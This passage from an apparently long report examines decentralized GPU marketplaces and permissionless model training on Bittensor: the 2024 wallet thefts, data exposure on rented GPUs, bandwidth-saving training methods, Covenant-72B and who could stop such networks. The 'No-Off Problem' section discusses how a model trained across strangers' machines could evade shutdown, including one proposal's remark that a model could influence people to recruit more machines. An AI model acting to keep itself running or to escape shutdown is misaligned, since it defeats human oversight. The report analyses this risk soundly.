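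Paying customers provide a check that token emissions lack, because a customer who rents a GPU and gets nothing will usually stop paying. Customers can still be cheated, but having their own money at stake gives them a reason to watch for fraud.

Emissions can still pay for useful work if the reward is based on something close to it. Gauntlet, the Bittensor system that pays for improvements to a model, has a reward much closer to useful work than Pearl's. Pearl's GPUs were real, unlike most of those registered with io.net, so some of them might have done useful work under a better reward.

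### The Bittensor thefts

In 2024, thieves stole tokens from Bittensor users without faking any work. They took the secret keys that control users' wallets.

In May 2024, someone used leaked credentials to publish a malicious version of Bittensor's software on PyPI, a public repository of Python software. It looked like a normal update but sent users' keys to the attacker. According to The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024), it was available for a week, and users who downloaded it and then made certain transactions were probably exposed.

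The attacker waited until July 2 to empty the wallets, taking about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. Opentensor noticed unusual transfers within 20 minutes and halted all transactions 15 minutes later. The halt limited the losses but also stopped every honest user from moving tokens, and transactions were still suspended about 35 hours after the last one went through.

Another safeguard was that the operators of a bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains, could shut it down. According to Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024), the attacker sent 3,000 TAO to Ethereum before the shutdown. Unaware of it, the attacker then sent 10,000 more, which never arrived. Manifold, which helped close the bridge, attributes the success largely to luck.

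Opentensor removed the malicious software and promised more audits and stricter checks on new releases. The thief had exploited users' trust in a single source for their software, not a failure of the blockchain, which accepts transfers from anyone who holds the right key.

The people behind the July theft may also have stolen more than 28,000 TAO, then worth $11.2 million, from one holder on June 1, according to Rekt's *Bittensor*. Later estimates of the total are higher. Bloomberg Law's *Alleged $30 Million Bittensor Thieves Must Face Wiretap Claims* (2025) reports a lawsuit over about $30.3 million against two former employees and a rejected applicant. In November 2025 a federal judge in California allowed wiretapping claims against them to proceed, without deciding whether they were responsible.

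A blockchain investigator known as ZachXBT traced some of the money through a privacy service and a series of digital art sales. Manning (2025), in *How Criminals Used Anime NFTs To Launder $28 Million Bittensor Hack*, notes that ZachXBT considered the evidence against a former Opentensor engineer circumstantial. The public ledger helped in tracing the tokens but was not enough to establish who had taken them.

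### Who can read a customer's data

Customers also have to trust providers with their data. Unless the machine has a protected chip, its owner can often read whatever the customer sends, including prompts, private documents and model weights.

Repeating a job on another machine does not detect data theft, because a provider can copy the data and still return the right answer. Fines may not deter it either. Lin and Zhang's audit rates assume that a cheating provider gains only the computing it saves, and they acknowledge that selling prompts could earn it more. Their design therefore sends outside machines only jobs whose data can be public. This is sensible, but it rules out much of what businesses would want to run.

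There are few public reports of marketplace providers stealing data, but this is weak evidence that theft is rare, since customers would probably never notice that their data had been copied. Lui and colleagues also warn that some providers secure their machines less well than others, so outsiders may be able to break in even when the provider is honest.

Ordinary GPU clouds also have serious security problems. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 25 companies that rent out GPUs, from April to July 2026. On some systems, one customer could read another's data, including data on services that answer public AI requests. In the worst case, the testers could run commands on another customer's system, which they demonstrated using two accounts of their own. Together, the weaknesses exposed information about banks, universities, AI developers and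 a national intelligence agency.

Within 90 days, every company had either confirmed a repair or made one that the testers could verify. When a company was slow or hostile, Nanos and colleagues told its customers and investors, and that worked. Such pressure depends on knowing who runs the machines and who has money at stake. Customers of an ordinary cloud usually also have a contract and a company they can sue, which makes fraud and carelessness more expensive for the company but does not prevent them.

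Some marketplace machines belong to ordinary cloud companies. Testers for SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* rented two machines through GPU.net, a marketplace linked to cryptocurrency, which listed their locations only as "North America" and "Australia". The machines were in the data centers of two established companies, NexGen Cloud in Montreal and Sharon AI in Melbourne. A customer who sees only the name of a continent cannot tell whether their data is in a professional data center or in a stranger's home, which may be less safe.

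## How a model is trained across strangers' machines

Unlike rendering or inference, training a large model requires many machines to keep billions of weights synchronized while they work. The main technical obstacle is exchanging the necessary data over the internet.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In the usual method, data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model and reads a different part of the training text. After each batch, each machine computes a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every weight. The machines average their gradients and all apply the result, so their copies stay identical.

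Epoch AI calculated how long this would take over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (here meaning fragments of text) in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. Each machine has to send its corrections and receive the average, at 32 bits per number:

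time per update = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

time for the run = 235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

For the exchange to take ten minutes instead of eight days, the model could have only about 600 million weights. Developers have found several ways around this limit, but each reduces quality, speed or openness.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes these exchanges less frequent. Each machine trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then sends a pseudo-gradient, which is the total change in its weights since the last exchange. According to Epoch AI, Douillard and colleagues could leave up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the DeepSeek example, that would cut the 5,000 years to about ten.

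The loss occurs because copies that train alone on different text drift apart, and averaging their separate changes gives a worse update than they would have computed together. The loss grows with the number of machines. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one machine to eight did as much harm as losing a third of the training compute. If every further eightfold increase did the same harm, a run on 10,000 machines would need about six times as much compute as a centralized run to produce an equally good model.

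Nobody has tested that extrapolation with close to 10,000 machines. It still gives some reason to doubt that thousands of small owners could match a large company, because the method works best with a few powerful participants.

### Making each update smaller

Developers can also compress the updates through quantization, which stores each number in fewer bits. Going from 32 bits to 4 makes an update eight times smaller, which would bring the ten years down to about 15 months. A later version of DiLoCo also sends the model's weights in portions while training continues, so the machines spend less time waiting.

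Sparsification leaves out most of the numbers and sends only the largest changes. Each machine records what it has not sent and adds most of it to the next update, so that those changes are not lost. Suppose a machine may send one change per round, and its three weights have changed by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. It sends the 0.9 and keeps the others. In the next round the changes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The machine sends the second weight's change, which is now the largest because it includes most of the earlier 0.5 as well as the new 0.3.

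SparseLoCo, the method behind Covenant-72B, combines rare exchanges with both kinds of compression. It divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends the 64 largest changes in each block. Every change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position:

uncompressed block = 4,096 × 32 bits = 131,072 bits

compressed block = 64 × 14 bits = 896 bits

The compressed block is 146 times smaller. For a model with 72.7 billion weights, an update shrinks from 291 gigabytes to about 2.

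These savings make the corrections late and approximate, but Epoch AI considers the damage modest in practice. For example, INTELLECT-1 scores about as well as an ordinary model released around the same time and trained with a similar amount of compute. Lidin and colleagues report that SparseLoCo even did better than methods that send every change, though several of these researchers helped invent SparseLoCo. Developers have not yet tried many of these techniques together or on very large models.

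### Splitting the model between machines

Even if participants send only small, infrequent updates, each one needs enough memory for the whole model. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, training a model the size of Covenant-72B requires about 1,160 gigabytes of memory, roughly the total on 48 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each.

Pipeline parallelism gives each machine only a few of the model's layers. The machine with the first layers processes a passage of text and sends its intermediate results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. Corrections then travel back along the chain. A home computer can take part because it never holds the full model, but it has to communicate during every training step.

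*Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* (Snewin) gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion weights in 32 layers, each on a different machine. The activations for one passage of about 4,000 tokens take up 67 megabytes. At 100 megabits per second, sending them from one machine to the next takes about 5 seconds, and a trip through the whole model takes almost three minutes. The same trip takes 0.18 seconds on a fast data-center network. Training requires hundreds of thousands of these trips.

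Pluralis, the startup where Snewin works, redesigned the layers so that their activations take far fewer numbers to describe. Each handover is then 100 times smaller and takes about 0.05 seconds over the same home connection. Developers have to use this special kind of model, but Pluralis reports that it performs about as well as a standard one at 8 billion weights.

Larger models should spend a smaller share of their time on communication. Epoch AI explains that when a model's layers get wider, the data passing between machines grows in proportion to the width, while the calculation grows with the square of the width.

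Unreliable machines cause problems that compression does not solve. More than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs took part in Pluralis's first public run, which finished in September 2025. Several machines held copies of each group of layers and had to average their updates, but Snewin reports that these averaging rounds often failed. Sometimes a machine averaged with only 10 percent of its peers. Repeating every failed round would have been too slow, so Pluralis let the copies diverge and averaged part of their weights after every five updates. Speeds also varied widely. An old T4 data-center card took about five times as long to process a batch as an RTX 3090.

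Current methods of splitting a model between machines slow training by about a third. In May 2026, Pluralis' live dashboard showed a later run processing 63 percent as many tokens as a data-center setup with the same computing power. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports a similar 65 percent for a model with 100 billion weights split between 16 machines at a time. That figure excludes pauses to synchronize copies of the same layers, which took up another 18 percent of the run.

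Opening training to anyone has been harder than scaling it up. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, runs a Bittensor subnet for this kind of training. In June 2025 it invited anyone to help train a model with 15 billion weights, and the system collapsed almost immediately from overload and deliberate attacks. Macrocosmos then switched to a model a tenth of that size and spent most of a year running more than 700 experiments. For Orion-100B, it chose and rented all the machines itself.

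*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* proposes a more radical method, which gives each group of layers its own training target so that no corrections need to pass between groups. The method's developers have shown this only with small models.

### Letting most machines only generate text

After training a model on a large body of text, developers usually improve it with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely.

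This suits scattered machines unusually well because most of them only need to run the model and return text, while a smaller group does the training. The machines that generate text can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for the latest weights.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. Epoch AI reports that more than 800 machines contributed, and that generating text took four times as much compute as the training itself. This was partly because Prime Intellect discarded sets of attempts in which every attempt at a problem earned the same score, since identical scores give no basis for reinforcing one attempt over another.

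Using an older version of the model makes the feedback slightly out of date and requires some calculations to be repeated with the new weights. Every machine also has to download the updated model. At 16 bits per weight, a model of this size is 64 gigabytes, which takes about 85 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. The TAO Daily, a Bittensor news site, reports that Covenant AI released a method in February 2026 that cuts this traffic more than a hundredfold with no loss of accuracy. The download would then take less than a minute.

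But reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from. Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-2 on QwQ-32B, a finished model from another developer. For INTELLECT-3, a larger reinforcement learning project, the company went back to centralized training.

### How Covenant-72B worked

Covenant-72B is the largest permissionless training run with a detailed public record. The startup Covenant AI organized it on Bittensor and presented the result in March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion weights and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to process the text and four to work out the corrections:

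FLOP of the run = 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³

The run used data parallelism with SparseLoCo, so each peer held a full copy of the model. It proceeded in rounds:

1. Each peer trained alone for 30 steps. In every step it read 192 passages of 2,048 tokens. Covenant AI fixed the time for this at 20 minutes.
2. The peer compressed its changes to about 2 gigabytes and uploaded them to its own storage space at Cloudflare.
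3. Gauntlet, the scoring system on Bittensor, selected at most 20 updates.
4. Every peer downloaded the selected updates, averaged them and applied the result, so all began the next round with the same model.

Lidin and colleagues report that everything apart from the 20 minutes of training took 70 seconds on average. The GPUs were therefore training about 94.5 percent of the time. For INTELLECT-1, a model one-seventh the size, the figure was about 82 percent. Its peers trained for 38 minutes at a time but then spent more than 8 minutes exchanging updates, which at 8 bits per weight were about five times as large as Covenant-72B's.

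The connection speeds in the paper are too slow for those 70 seconds. Lidin and colleagues assume that peers upload at no more than 110 megabits per second and download at no more than 500. At those speeds, uploading 2 gigabytes takes about 145 seconds, and downloading 19 other updates takes ten minutes. The 70 seconds are probably right, because *Checkpoint-One*, a Covenant AI progress report from early in the run, also put the overhead at 6 percent. The speeds would nearly fit if they were in megabytes per second, but that would mean the peers had connections of several gigabits per second, which are normal in data centers and rare in homes.

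The design also makes it hard to add contributors, because each peer downloads every selected update. With 200 contributors instead of 20, each peer would have to fetch about 400 gigabytes per round. Covenant AI said during the run that it was working on ways to include more participants and require less hardware from each.

### How long it took and how fast it ran

The batch size gives an estimate of the number of rounds. An average of 16.9 peers contributed to each one:

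tokens per round = 16.9 peers × 30 steps × 192 passages × 2,048 tokens ≈ 199 million

number of rounds = 1.1 trillion ÷ 199 million ≈ 5,500

At 21 minutes and 10 seconds per round, that takes 81 days, at an average speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. But the final saved copy of the model is labeled round 6,190, which implies 91 days and about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The gap may be partly because Covenant AI could only estimate how much text its peers processed, and reduced the estimate to allow for failed uploads.

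The run may have taken longer than either figure. It began on September 12, 2025, and The TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* had reported its completion by early February 2026, about 150 days later. Pauses and slow rounds may therefore have taken up to two months. The validator that kept the official copy of the model sometimes ran out of memory, which caused peers to fall out of sync. Participation was also lower than expected, and the organizers had to lengthen the training schedule to reach their target.

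At 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the whole network matched about 150 H100s running at 40 percent of their top 16-bit speed. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the network's speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 15 times as high. That estimate cannot be right for this run, which would have finished in six days at that speed.

### Who took part

Anyone could join the training of Covenant-72B, but each peer needed at least eight B200 GPUs (a newer generation than the H100) or equivalent hardware, which ruled out ordinary computers. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* describes the contributors as "a few dozen anonymous miners on home internet connections", which is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

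Cruz estimates that renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour and concludes that "almost no one can join". Cruz is promoting a rival system, but the price supports the point. At that rate, 91 days of computing by an average of 16.9 contributing peers would cost about $1.8 million. Adding the peers whose updates Gauntlet did not select would bring the total to about $2.7 million.

The number of owners is uncertain. Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identities during the run. They call this a minimum because an identity on Bittensor can pass from one owner to another. However, one owner can also register several identities, so fewer than 70 people or companies may have been behind them.

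Covenant-72B therefore showed that data-center customers who don't need to know or trust each other can train a large model together. This was an achievement, since earlier runs of comparable size admitted only approved participants. Covenant-72B provides little evidence that gaming computers could do the same. Pluralis's run on more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs performed about 1/290 as much computation.

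### How good the model is

Lidin and colleagues compare Covenant-72B with two models of similar size that came from ordinary data centers, Meta's Llama 2 70B and LLM360's K2. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion weights) | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
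| ARC-Easy, easier science questions | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as K2 and slightly worse than Llama 2. That is a respectable result, since it used about 12 percent less compute than K2 and 43 percent less than Llama 2. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training over the internet, because the three models also differ in their training data and methods.

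The MMLU score depends heavily on the last stage of training. For the final 14 billion tokens, about 1.3 percent of the total, Covenant AI switched to a richer data mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. During that stage, the score rose from 62.5, below both competitors, to 67.1, above both. Most of the model's other scores changed by less than a point.

These competitors were also old by the time Covenant-72B appeared; Llama 2 dates from 2023. Clark writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it was "a bit old fashioned" for 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with open models, but still treats the run as a meaningful success for distributed training.

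After further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B followed precise instructions better than K2's chat version (64.7 percent against 45.5) but did much worse on school mathematics problems (63.9 percent against 79.0).

### How other runs compare

The table lists the main runs that trained one model on machines in many places. The FLOP figures use the same formula as above.

| Run | Date | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Permissionless | Blockchain |
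|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | No | – |
| INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect | 2025 | 32 billion | – | – | – | – |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | No | – |
| Node0-7.5B, Pluralis | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | Yes | None described |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | Bittensor |
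| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis | May 2026 | 8 billion | 532 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Yes | None described |
| Pluralis-13B, Pluralis | September 2026 | 13 billion | 62.4 billion | 4.9 × 10²¹ | Yes | None described |
| Orion-100B, Macrocosmos | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | No | Software developed on Bittensor |

A dash marks details that neither Epoch AI nor Lidin and colleagues report. The dates and token counts for Pluralis come from its *What is Agora?*, which describes its current training system. Pluralis calls the system permissionless, but one of its programs has to authorize each machine before it can join.

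Outsiders may contribute little of the computing power even when they are allowed to join a training run. In May 2026, Pluralis' dashboard showed that the machines training its 8-billion-weight model together had about the computing power of 28 H100s. Pluralis supplied 92 percent of that, and everyone else supplied the equivalent of little more than two H100s.

More computation also doesn't guarantee a better model. Consilience was trained with almost five times as many FLOP as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven of the tests above. It got 24.2 percent on MMLU, about what random guessing among four answers would get. That score comes from its first training run, and Nous Research has continued the project since.

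The number of weights is an even weaker guide. Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B but used about 1/700 as much computation. Macrocosmos stopped training it after about two days to save money. Cruz describes the run as a test of the system rather than an attempt to produce a useful model, and as a test it succeeded. It used 48 A100s, an older Nvidia data-center GPU, spread over five sites in the United States.

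Cruz also argues that this approach is cheaper. It is cheaper to join, since one A100 rents for $1.25 an hour, but the training costs about the same. A full copy of Orion-100B runs on 16 separate A100s that together cost about $20 an hour, compared with $50 for a Covenant peer. Going by the reported speeds and pauses, those 16 GPUs perform about 36 percent of a Covenant peer's computation for 40 percent of the price.

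The company 0G Labs says it trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, months before Covenant-72B. CryptoDiffer's *0G Labs Begins Public Retrain of 107B Parameter AI Model* (2026) reports that the company began training it again in March 2026, this time in public. As Orion-100B shows, a claim about the number of weights means little without knowing how many tokens the model was trained on.

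Distributed training doesn't always involve strangers. Core Automation's run in November 2026, for example, was distributed across two sites. Such a run can use similar methods to save bandwidth, but it doesn't have to deal with participants who cheat or leave without warning.

### The trillion-weight run

Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 and said it would continue training elsewhere, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, took over the subnet that had trained Covenant-72B and relaunched it as Teutonic. The TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* quotes Steeves as promising, "We are going to train 1 Trillion." BlockEden.xyz reported that the run would take place in mid-to-late May and train a model with 14 times as many weights as Covenant-72B.

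It does not appear to have happened. The subnet has instead released Teutonic-I, a model with 8.6 billion weights, produced by a contest that ran from June 2 to August 10. The model's page, dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, explains the rules. The current best model is called the "king". Anyone can download it, train it further by any method and submit the result. If the new version predicts text better by a large enough margin, it becomes the king and the next challengers start from it.

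This avoids delays from slow connections, since miners exchange nothing while they train, but it gives up the main benefit of pooling hardware. In Covenant-72B, about 17 peers worked on the same model at once, and the run used all their updates. In the contest, improvements come only one at a time and the work of losing challengers is wasted; 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded.

Each miner also needs enough hardware to train the whole model. At the usual 16 bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights needs 16,000 gigabytes of memory. Every serious competitor would need about 110 B200s, compared with eight for Covenant-72B, and would pay almost $700 an hour for them at Cruz's prices.

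Steeves, who says he wrote the earlier subnet's reward system, defends the change. He argues that the old design forced everyone to use the same hardware and left little room for better ideas, while a contest rewards any trick that improves the model. Macrocosmos had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar contest on its own subnet. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that this contest produced models with up to 14 billion weights, but that every miner had to fit the entire model on their own hardware and that winner-takes-all rewards encouraged miners to hoard their models. Macrocosmos began splitting models between machines to fix both problems.

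Teutonic-I gives Steeves some support. It averages 62.3 percent over 11 tests, compared with 57.6 percent for Covenant-72B, which has more than eight times as many weights. The comparison is not conclusive, because nobody outside the project has reproduced the scores, and dendriteholdings does not name the 12 datasets in the contest or report checking the training data for test questions. Miners could also use other data, and because they did not have to disclose how they trained, nobody can work out how much computation the model took.

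The subnet may have handled larger models in between. The TAO Daily's *Connito just released their whitepaper. Here’s what’s interesting about the subnet* mentions in passing that by May the subnet had shown it could train models with more than 80 billion weights, and The TAO Daily's *Teutonic (SN3) Is Cooking a 24B Looped Transformer* describes plans for a model with 24 billion. Neither claim is documented in as much detail as Covenant-72B, and no later permissionless run is known to have used more computation.

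greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a larger successor with about 110 billion weights, of which about 7.3 billion are active for any one token. So far, its weights are only random numbers from which miners can begin training.

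## Who can stop a network or a training run

A few people and companies still have a great deal of power on today's networks, although some people fear that nobody could stop a dangerous model trained on strangers' machines. They worry because a government can stop an ordinary training run by ordering one company to switch off its data center, but it can't do that when the machines belong to many strangers.

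### The No-Off Problem

Long (2024) named this fear the "No-Off Problem" in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*. Long imagines participants training and running a model together and earning a share of the income in proportion to the computing they contributed. Each machine holds only a piece of the model, and several machines hold copies of each piece. The model keeps working as long as the machines still online together hold every piece.

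To shut down Long's network, many owners would have to disconnect their machines within a short time, whereas a few people can cut the power to a data center. Each owner who disconnected would give up income, and the more valuable the model, the more they would lose. The same income would give newcomers a reason to join. Long adds that a model able to influence people could use that influence to get more machines added.

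Outsiders might still sabotage the training by joining the network and sending bad updates. They would lose their deposits, but a government might accept that cost in an emergency. Sabotage works only if the network checks no more than a sample of the work, so better protection against fraud would make a dangerous run harder to stop. If the network could check everything with little computation, Long writes, the last resort might be physical, such as disrupting communication links.

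Long overstates the difficulty of shutting down a model by saying that all participants must agree to leave. Long also says the model stops working if any piece is missing. Suppose it has 32 pieces and ten copies of each, with one copy on each of 320 machines. If a random half of the machines went offline at once, the model would have a 97 percent chance of continuing to work. If 90 percent did, its chance would be about one in a trillion. A slow shutdown would be less effective, because the remaining machines could make new copies. Most owners would therefore have to act quickly, but a few holdouts could not keep the model running.

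### The case that open participation lowers risk

Long still concludes that this kind of training would make advanced AI safer overall. Long has a stake in that conclusion as founder and chief executive of Pluralis, a startup that wants to build models this way, according to Weiss (2025), in *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*.

Part of Long's argument is that companies cut corners on safety because they fear rivals will get ahead. If a shared network could gather more computing power than any company, Long expects developers to cooperate on its models instead, and smaller countries could own part of them. This depends on a network reaching that scale, and none is close.

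Long also expects more transparency. If everyone can see the training data and the method, nobody can secretly train a model to behave badly. Covenant-72B came fairly close to this, because Covenant AI chose the data and named its main source. But opening a project to everyone does not make it transparent. In Teutonic, the contest that followed on the same subnet, miners can use any data and do not have to disclose it.

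People who want to misuse a published model can remove its safeguards by training it further. Long therefore wants models whose weights nobody can extract, meaning that collecting the pieces would take more computing than retraining the model. Nobody could then change the model without the consent of its many owners. But the owners' income would also depend on the network's survival, giving them another reason to keep it running. Covenant-72B had no such protection, since every peer held a full copy.

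### Who has power over existing networks

Core developers have the most direct power. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) describes a "triumvirate" of three participants with ties to the Opentensor Foundation who can propose and enact upgrades to Bittensor. An upgrade can change almost any rule, including who gets paid. Opentensor could also halt every transaction, as it did after the July 2024 theft.

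Control of the code is concentrated too. *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) reports that nine core code repositories passed to one new organization, Latent 11, on April 2, 2026. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) reports that by July a single repository held the code for the blockchain, its tools and its website, and that "the keyholders" still had to sign each upgrade. Anyone can copy and change public code, but the changes don't affect the network until the people who run the network adopt them.

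Large token holders and validators are often companies that a regulator could easily find. Yuma, a subsidiary of the investment company Digital Currency Group, has more than $200 million staked on Bittensor, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise*. That would be about 8 percent of all TAO at the network's May market value of $2.4 billion. Gaspar reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken was the second-largest validator on root, the part of Bittensor that covers all subnets. Even a single subnet can have an owner that is easy to identify. Astrid Intelligence, a listed British company, keeps the owner key of Subnet 127 while another firm, Zils, operates it, according to Astrid's *Subnet 127 update*.

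Other networks also depend on companies. io.net checks which GPUs are real, and Overclock Labs runs the software that connects Akash's home GPUs. Providers usually have to sell their tokens to pay their bills, often on an exchange that knows who its customers are. Circle, which issues USDC, can freeze it in a particular wallet.

Anyone with enough hardware could join Covenant-72B, but several parties could have interrupted it:

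| Who | Role in the run | Likely effect of a refusal to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant AI | Designed the run, supplied the data and software, adjusted the training | The run stops unless someone else takes over |
| The main validator | Chose whose updates counted, kept the official copy of the model | Peers have no agreed model until another validator steps in |
| Cloudflare | Stored the peers' updates | The run pauses while peers move to another storage company |
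| Bittensor's keyholders | Approved changes to the blockchain that paid the peers | Payments change or stop |
| Owners and hosts of the machines | Supplied about 24 peers at a time, each with at least eight B200s | The run survives a few departures but not most of them |

Cloudflare stored every participant's updates, which let the peers exchange them without connecting to each other directly but put all the updates with one company. Together the peers had about 195 B200s at any one time, if each brought only the minimum. Chips like these are normally in data centers, whose operators know who rents or owns the machines.

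### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

In April 2026 Covenant AI publicly accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling the network. Fortune (2025) describes Steeves as a former Google engineer who founded Bittensor in 2019.

Covenant AI ran three subnets: Templar, which had trained Covenant-72B; Basilica, which supplied computing; and Grail, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its founder, Sam Dare, had worked at Opentensor, and Steeves co-wrote the paper that introduced Gauntlet. The owner of the Lium subnet, known as Fish, says Steeves built the first versions of Templar and Grail, gave Dare Templar's owner key for free and donated start-up funds. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* reports these claims and gives the fullest account of the dispute, though TAO Daily is a Bittensor news site.

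The quarrel came soon after Covenant AI's success with Covenant-72B, which had helped set off a 90 percent rise in TAO's price. Templar's own token had gained about 400 percent in a month, according to The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder*.

On April 9, Dare announced that Covenant AI was leaving. As The Block reported, Dare wrote that Steeves effectively controlled the triumvirate and called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre". Dare also accused Steeves of suspending emissions to Covenant's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its own channels, declaring its infrastructure obsolete, and timing large token sales to put pressure on the company.

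Steeves replied the next day that he had no power to suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they were not running and were burning nearly all their miners' rewards, and that the sales were less than 1 percent of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He also said he had briefly stopped Dare from deleting critical posts but later restored that ability. He said he did not know what the accusation about infrastructure meant, and he did not respond to the claim that he controlled the triumvirate.

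The two accounts of the emissions may be partly compatible. At the time, a subnet's emissions depended on how much TAO people moved into and out of it, so any large holder could reduce them by selling. Steeves would have needed no special power to do this, although a founder's sales might also encourage others to sell. Steeves's remark about burned rewards is plausible, because Gaspar cites data from April 16 showing that 67 of Bittensor's 128 subnets were burning at least 99 percent of their rewards.

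Gaspar says that Steeves "dispelled" many of the allegations, but a denial does not disprove them, and Gaspar owns a business that benefits from interest in Bittensor. Gaspar's own description of the triumvirate supports Dare's broader point that very few people controlled upgrades, though it does not show that Steeves directed the other members.

Dare's conduct also drew criticism. Within hours of the announcement, wallets linked to Dare sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million. TAO Daily cites blockchain records of two transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO. On April 10 The Defiant noted that nobody had independently verified the sale and that Dare had not commented. A month later Gaspar reported that Covenant AI had sold all its subnet tokens.

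TAO fell from $338 to $285 within two hours and later to about $253, losing close to $900 million in market value. Templar's token lost almost 63 percent in a day. Many in the community called the exit a "rug pull", in which founders sell their tokens and abandon their investors. TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit* describes how other subnet owners rejected Dare's account, but they had their own interest in restoring confidence. The sale is a reason to doubt Dare's motives, but it has no bearing on who could change Bittensor's rules.

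### What became of the subnets and the company

Covenant AI shut down its three subnets, according to BlockEden.xyz. Four days after the exit, Steeves had Teutonic running on Templar's old subnet, although Dare still held the owner key. Steeves could presumably replace the subnet's scoring rules without the key because they are in software that validators run. The TAO Daily reports that he told people not to buy the subnet's token for now, because Dare might still be able to take the money they put in.

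Covenant AI's departure therefore ended its own project but not the subnet. It also led Bittensor's developers to change who can own one. Previously, as TAO Daily's *Locked Stake & Conviction* explains, an owner registered a subnet once and held it indefinitely. Since July 2026, someone else can take over a subnet that is more than a year old by locking up enough of its tokens. A challenger's claim grows over time:

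claim = tokens locked × (1 − e^(−days ÷ 43))

After 43 days, the claim equals about 63 percent of the locked tokens. In August the developers set the takeover threshold at a claim of 18 percent of a subnet's eligible tokens, held under a single key, according to Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026). A challenger who locked 20 percent would reach it after about 99 days. The owner's tokens count in full immediately, so the owner can respond at the last moment. Manifold Labs' *Conviction Will Be Quiet* concludes that a challenge succeeds only if the owner cannot afford to match it.

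Investors can now replace an owner who sells everything and leaves. But the change also shows how much power the core developers have, since they rewrote the ownership rules for every subnet and had adjusted the threshold twice more by the end of August. In February, Steeves presented a plan to replace the triumvirate with a rotating group of leading subnet operators and validators by the end of 2026.

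Covenant AI does not appear to have released another model since it left. Steeves alleges that it was trying to raise money on the strength of Covenant-72B.

### Stopping the run, the payments or the model

If a government had wanted to stop Covenant-72B, its options would have depended on whether it acted during training, cut off the peers' income or waited until the model was public.

The training had an obvious organizer, as did the other large joint runs, from INTELLECT-1 to Orion-100B. They had organizers for a practical reason, which is that training a large model requires decisions along the way. Bitcoin can manage without an organizer partly because its miners repeat the same kind of puzzle forever. Lidin and colleagues report that progress began to level off late in the Covenant-72B run, so the team reduced the size of each shared update by about a third. It also had to lengthen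 the schedule. Without someone to make such changes, the run might have continued but produced a worse model.

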